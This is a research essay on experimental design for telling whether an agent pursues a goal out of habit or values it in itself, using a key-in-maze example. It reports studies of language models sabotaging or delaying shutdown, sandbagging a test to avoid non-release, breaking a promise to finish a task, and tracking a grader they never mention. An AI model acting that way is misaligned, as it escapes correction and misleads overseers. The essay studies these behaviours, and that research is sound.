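Larger models need a separate analysis because their training differs. Suppose a small model fetches useless keys in 40% of runs and a large one in 10%. That difference alone doesn't show why the large model fetches fewer. Comparing how each model responds to extra planning is more informative. If full planning cuts the small model's rate to 5% but leaves the large model's at 10%, the large model's remaining detours may have a different cause. Each model size also needs its own set of known agents.

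### What each cause predicts

The table gives predictions for an agent that could plan well if it used its planner. In the last two columns, the agent knows that keys are useless. The last column repeats the earlier preparation test, in which the agent finds the key-making tool in a room with no keys in sight and can carry it into the maze.

| Cause | Deeper planning | Broader search | Learning that the key is useless | New tool in the maze | Tool in an earlier room |
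|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action habit | No change unless the planner takes control | No change unless the planner takes control | Little change | Ignores it | Leaves it |
| Cached value | Fewer detours | Little change | Fewer detours only if the stored estimate responds to the news | Uses it only if planning is shallow | Takes it only if the search stops soon after reaching a key |
| Action prior | Little change | Fewer detours | Little change until the search tries skipping the key | Probably ignores it | Probably leaves it |
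| False belief | May make more detours | May find new routes | Stops | Ignores it | Leaves it |
| Habitually selected goal | Continues, with better routes | Continues, with more routes | Continues unless the news changes which goal it selects | Uses it | Leaves it unless something broader triggers the goal |
| Terminal goal | Continues | Continues | Continues | Uses it if the cost is low enough | Takes it if the cost is low enough |

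Only the result in the last column separates a terminal goal from a habitually selected goal. That result is also the easiest to misread, because an agent might carry every tool it finds. The experimenter should therefore leave the stone-making tool in the same room and make the agent give up three steps for each tool it takes.

An agent's detours may have more than one of these causes. A cached value might account for half of them and a terminal goal for the rest. Deeper planning would then make the detours less frequent, but their rate would level off above zero. The rate that remains when planning is deepest and broadest is better evidence about a terminal goal than the size of the drop.

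### How much the results should change our minds

Suppose the known agents gave the following probabilities. The last column is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more likely a result is if the agent has a terminal goal than if it has a habit.

| Result | Probability given a terminal goal | Probability given a habit | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps fetching useless keys under deep planning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
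| Uses a new route to a useless key | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Both, if the results are independent | 0.54 | 0.01 | 54 |

An experimenter who initially gave a terminal goal a 10% chance would have odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 54 gives 54 to 9, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%. This assumes that a terminal goal and a habit are the only possibilities.

The result depends heavily on the kind of habit. If the habit sits in the action prior, deep planning does little to remove it, and the probability of persistence given a habit might be 0.6 instead of 0.2. The ratio for persistence then falls from 4.5 to 1.5. Even if the ratio for the new route stays at 12, the combined ratio is only 18, and the same experimenter ends up at 67%. Broadening the search as well should help by making this habit less likely to persist.

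Independence is also doubtful, because the same feature of the agent might produce both results. Suppose that every agent of either kind that uses the new route also keeps fetching keys under deep planning. The probability of seeing both results is then the probability of seeing the new route, so the combined ratio is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, and the experimenter's final probability is 57%. Counting how many known agents show both results is safer than multiplying the separate ratios.

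The ratio is also unreliable when the sample is small. With 20 agents of each kind, 12 with a terminal goal and one with a habit would have used the new route. If one more agent with a habit had used it, the ratio would have been 6 instead of 12. Testing the same agent in a thousand mazes wouldn't fix this, because its results would still show only one way a habit can turn out.

If the agent stops fetching useless keys under deep planning, a habit is favoured by 8 to 1, because the probability of stopping is 0.8 for a habit and 0.1 for a terminal goal. With these numbers, stopping is stronger evidence for a habit than persisting is for a terminal goal. Failing to use the new route favours a habit by only about 2.4 to 1 (0.95 to 0.4), because many agents with a terminal goal would also fail to use it.

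Above all, the ratio of 54 applies only to the kinds of habit the experimenter included. An agent with a habitually selected goal might persist with probability 0.9 and use the new route with probability 0.6, just like an agent with a terminal goal, so neither result would distinguish them. The experimenter should add a fourth known agent, which chooses "get the key" from a stored value and then plans how to reach it. A fifth could plan well but wrongly believe that chests will appear.

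### Instructions with two possible meanings

A language model may fetch a useless key because it treats fetching the key as part of its task. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) found this kind of problem in a well-known shutdown test. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems. One explanation was self-preservation.

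Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, built a similar test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, it was told that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted it as complying only if it made that request immediately. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

| What the model learned about shutdown | Complied immediately |
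|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it submits its answers | 100% |

(The measure was strict. If the model looked through some files before complying, that counted as a failure, so the 7% doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.)

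Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time once the instructions were clear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the original test offers little evidence that the models value survival for its own sake, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival.

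Clear instructions don't always have this effect. Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced the resistance but didn't end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, found that the wording and position of the instruction mattered. The models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most general instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

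One commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post made the good objection that a clear order may outweigh a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown without removing them. This affects how to word the message about keys. An obedient model that values keys might still leave them alone if told "Don't pick up the key", whereas "The key opens nothing" gives the model a fact and lets it choose. The prompt should also state exactly what counts toward the score, for example only the number of steps.

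*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, from a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. The models read that if they scored above 50% in arithmetic, the developers wouldn't release them and would remove some of what the models had learned. DeepSeek's R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, although it could get nearly everything right.

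In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence saying that the developers wanted to find out whether they could deploy it, and R1 seems to have inferred that they wanted a low score. After Kroiz and colleagues removed the sentence and made other changes, R1's rate fell to 4.2% and o3's fell from 31.6% to zero. They conclude that confusion about the instructions fully explained the low scores.

That conclusion is too strong, because the other changes also made the threat less prominent. One version included a comment instructing models to ignore the section about consequences. The other mentioned the consequences only in a record of old changes, with a note that the developers had removed them from the main text. A model that cared about its release might have overlooked the threat or followed the comment. In the key experiment, the two prompts should differ only in whether they include the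 message that the key is useless.

Kroiz and colleagues also advise against giving a model both a questionable action and a reason to take it. A long explanation of how to pick up keys creates a similar problem in a maze without doors. The experimenter could move the explanation to an earlier practice maze, or give the key an invented name and explain what it does only when it has a use. If the detours disappear when the key is called a "dax", the model was probably responding to what the word "key" means in games.

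### A model that suspects a test

A lone key in an empty maze looks like a puzzle clue, so a model may pick it up on the assumption that the experimenter must have put it there for a reason. It may also leave the key because it identifies the maze as a test of whether it wastes time. In the shutdown experiment, 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply at once included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When Gemini had received a warning in advance, it failed much less often, but 89% of those failures included such speculation.

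Kroiz and colleagues recommend situations that could plausibly occur in real life. The experimenter could keep the same design but replace the maze with a coding job and the key with a database password. The coding assistant used to need the password for this job, but the job no longer uses the database, and the assistant can see this. The experimenter then counts how often it still requests the password, and checks whether it looks for another way to get it when the usual form is unavailable.

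Another remedy is to change the model's beliefs without mentioning them in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues do this by training two copies of a model on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader wants one thing and another party wants the opposite. In the other copy's documents, their wishes are swapped. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose wishes the model follows.

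Such training can have a large effect. Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during training, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. A late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and in 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

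The experimenter could tell one copy of the agent that leftover keys open valuable chests in later mazes, and tell the other that the game deletes them. If only the first copy fetches spare keys, it probably does so because it expects to use them. If both copies fetch them equally often, the cause could be either a habit or a terminal goal, and the experimenter can go on to the tests of planning and new means.

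This breaks the rule about fixed weights, because both copies get more training. But they start out identical and train on similar amounts of text, so any difference between them should come from what the documents claim. The experimenter would still need to check that each copy remembers the claim while in the maze, because Højmark and colleagues found that in some tasks their models often failed to recall what they had learned.

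### Other reasons to want a key

An agent that has learned from thousands of graded tasks might collect keys that open nothing because it expects the grader to approve of a full inventory. It would then be pursuing keys as an instrumental goal, and deep planning wouldn't stop it. The experimenter can use the pairs of artificial documents here too, writing in one copy that graders reward spare keys and in the other that graders penalise them.

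Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) suggests that the two probably lie on a continuum. An agent might likewise value a key a little in itself and much more as a way to please a grader, so the experimenter should measure how many steps it will give up for a key that brings no other benefit.

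The earlier gate that confiscates keys can remove most of the remaining benefits. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues similarly say that matched versions of their office tasks can show that usefulness affects behaviour but don't rule out every other cause.

It is also unclear exactly what the agent wants. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that it is hard to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it. An agent that collects keys might value keys, anything it can carry, or the growing row of icons on the screen. Langosco and colleagues' agent sometimes tried to reach that row. The stone-making tool tests whether the agent values any object it can carry. Hiding the row, or adding icons without adding keys, tests whether it values the display.

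### Reasons that a model gives for its actions

A language model's reasoning, or its answer when asked, may suggest why it picked up the key, but that explanation still needs testing. *Model Incrimination* (2026) recommends reading the reasoning first to form hypotheses, then changing the environment to test them. Its companion post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, reports that careful changes to the prompt and environment were by far the most effective method.

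Suppose the model writes, "I might need this key later." The experimenter can make it clear that there is no later maze and see whether the model still takes the key. If it does, the stated reason probably wasn't why it took the key. It may have been a plausible explanation for a move the model would have made anyway.

The reasoning can also omit a cause. Højmark and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs, in about 5% of sampled training runs, that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned. A transcript that doesn't mention tests or graders is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't thinking about them.

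Direct questions are no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and training to an ordinary Llama model and to a version with a known hidden objective, and concluded that neither could reliably report on itself. If a model with a planted objective can't describe it accurately, a model's statement that it doesn't care about keys may be wrong too.

The known agents can also help here, provided they don't state their motives. *AuditBench* notes that models that readily confess are poor substitutes for models with concealed aims. If the key-rewarded agents all write "I love keys" in their reasoning, a method that relies on reading their reasoning will do well on them but may still fail on the unknown agent.

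Scoring only what the agent does is therefore safer. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), researchers compared a model's choice among six action codes with a target they had fixed in advance and hidden from it. For the key experiment, the experimenter would write down before each run which move each explanation predicts. For example, in the maze where a useless key is available only through the new tool, using the tool would count as evidence for a terminal goal or a habitually selected goal, whatever reason the model gave.
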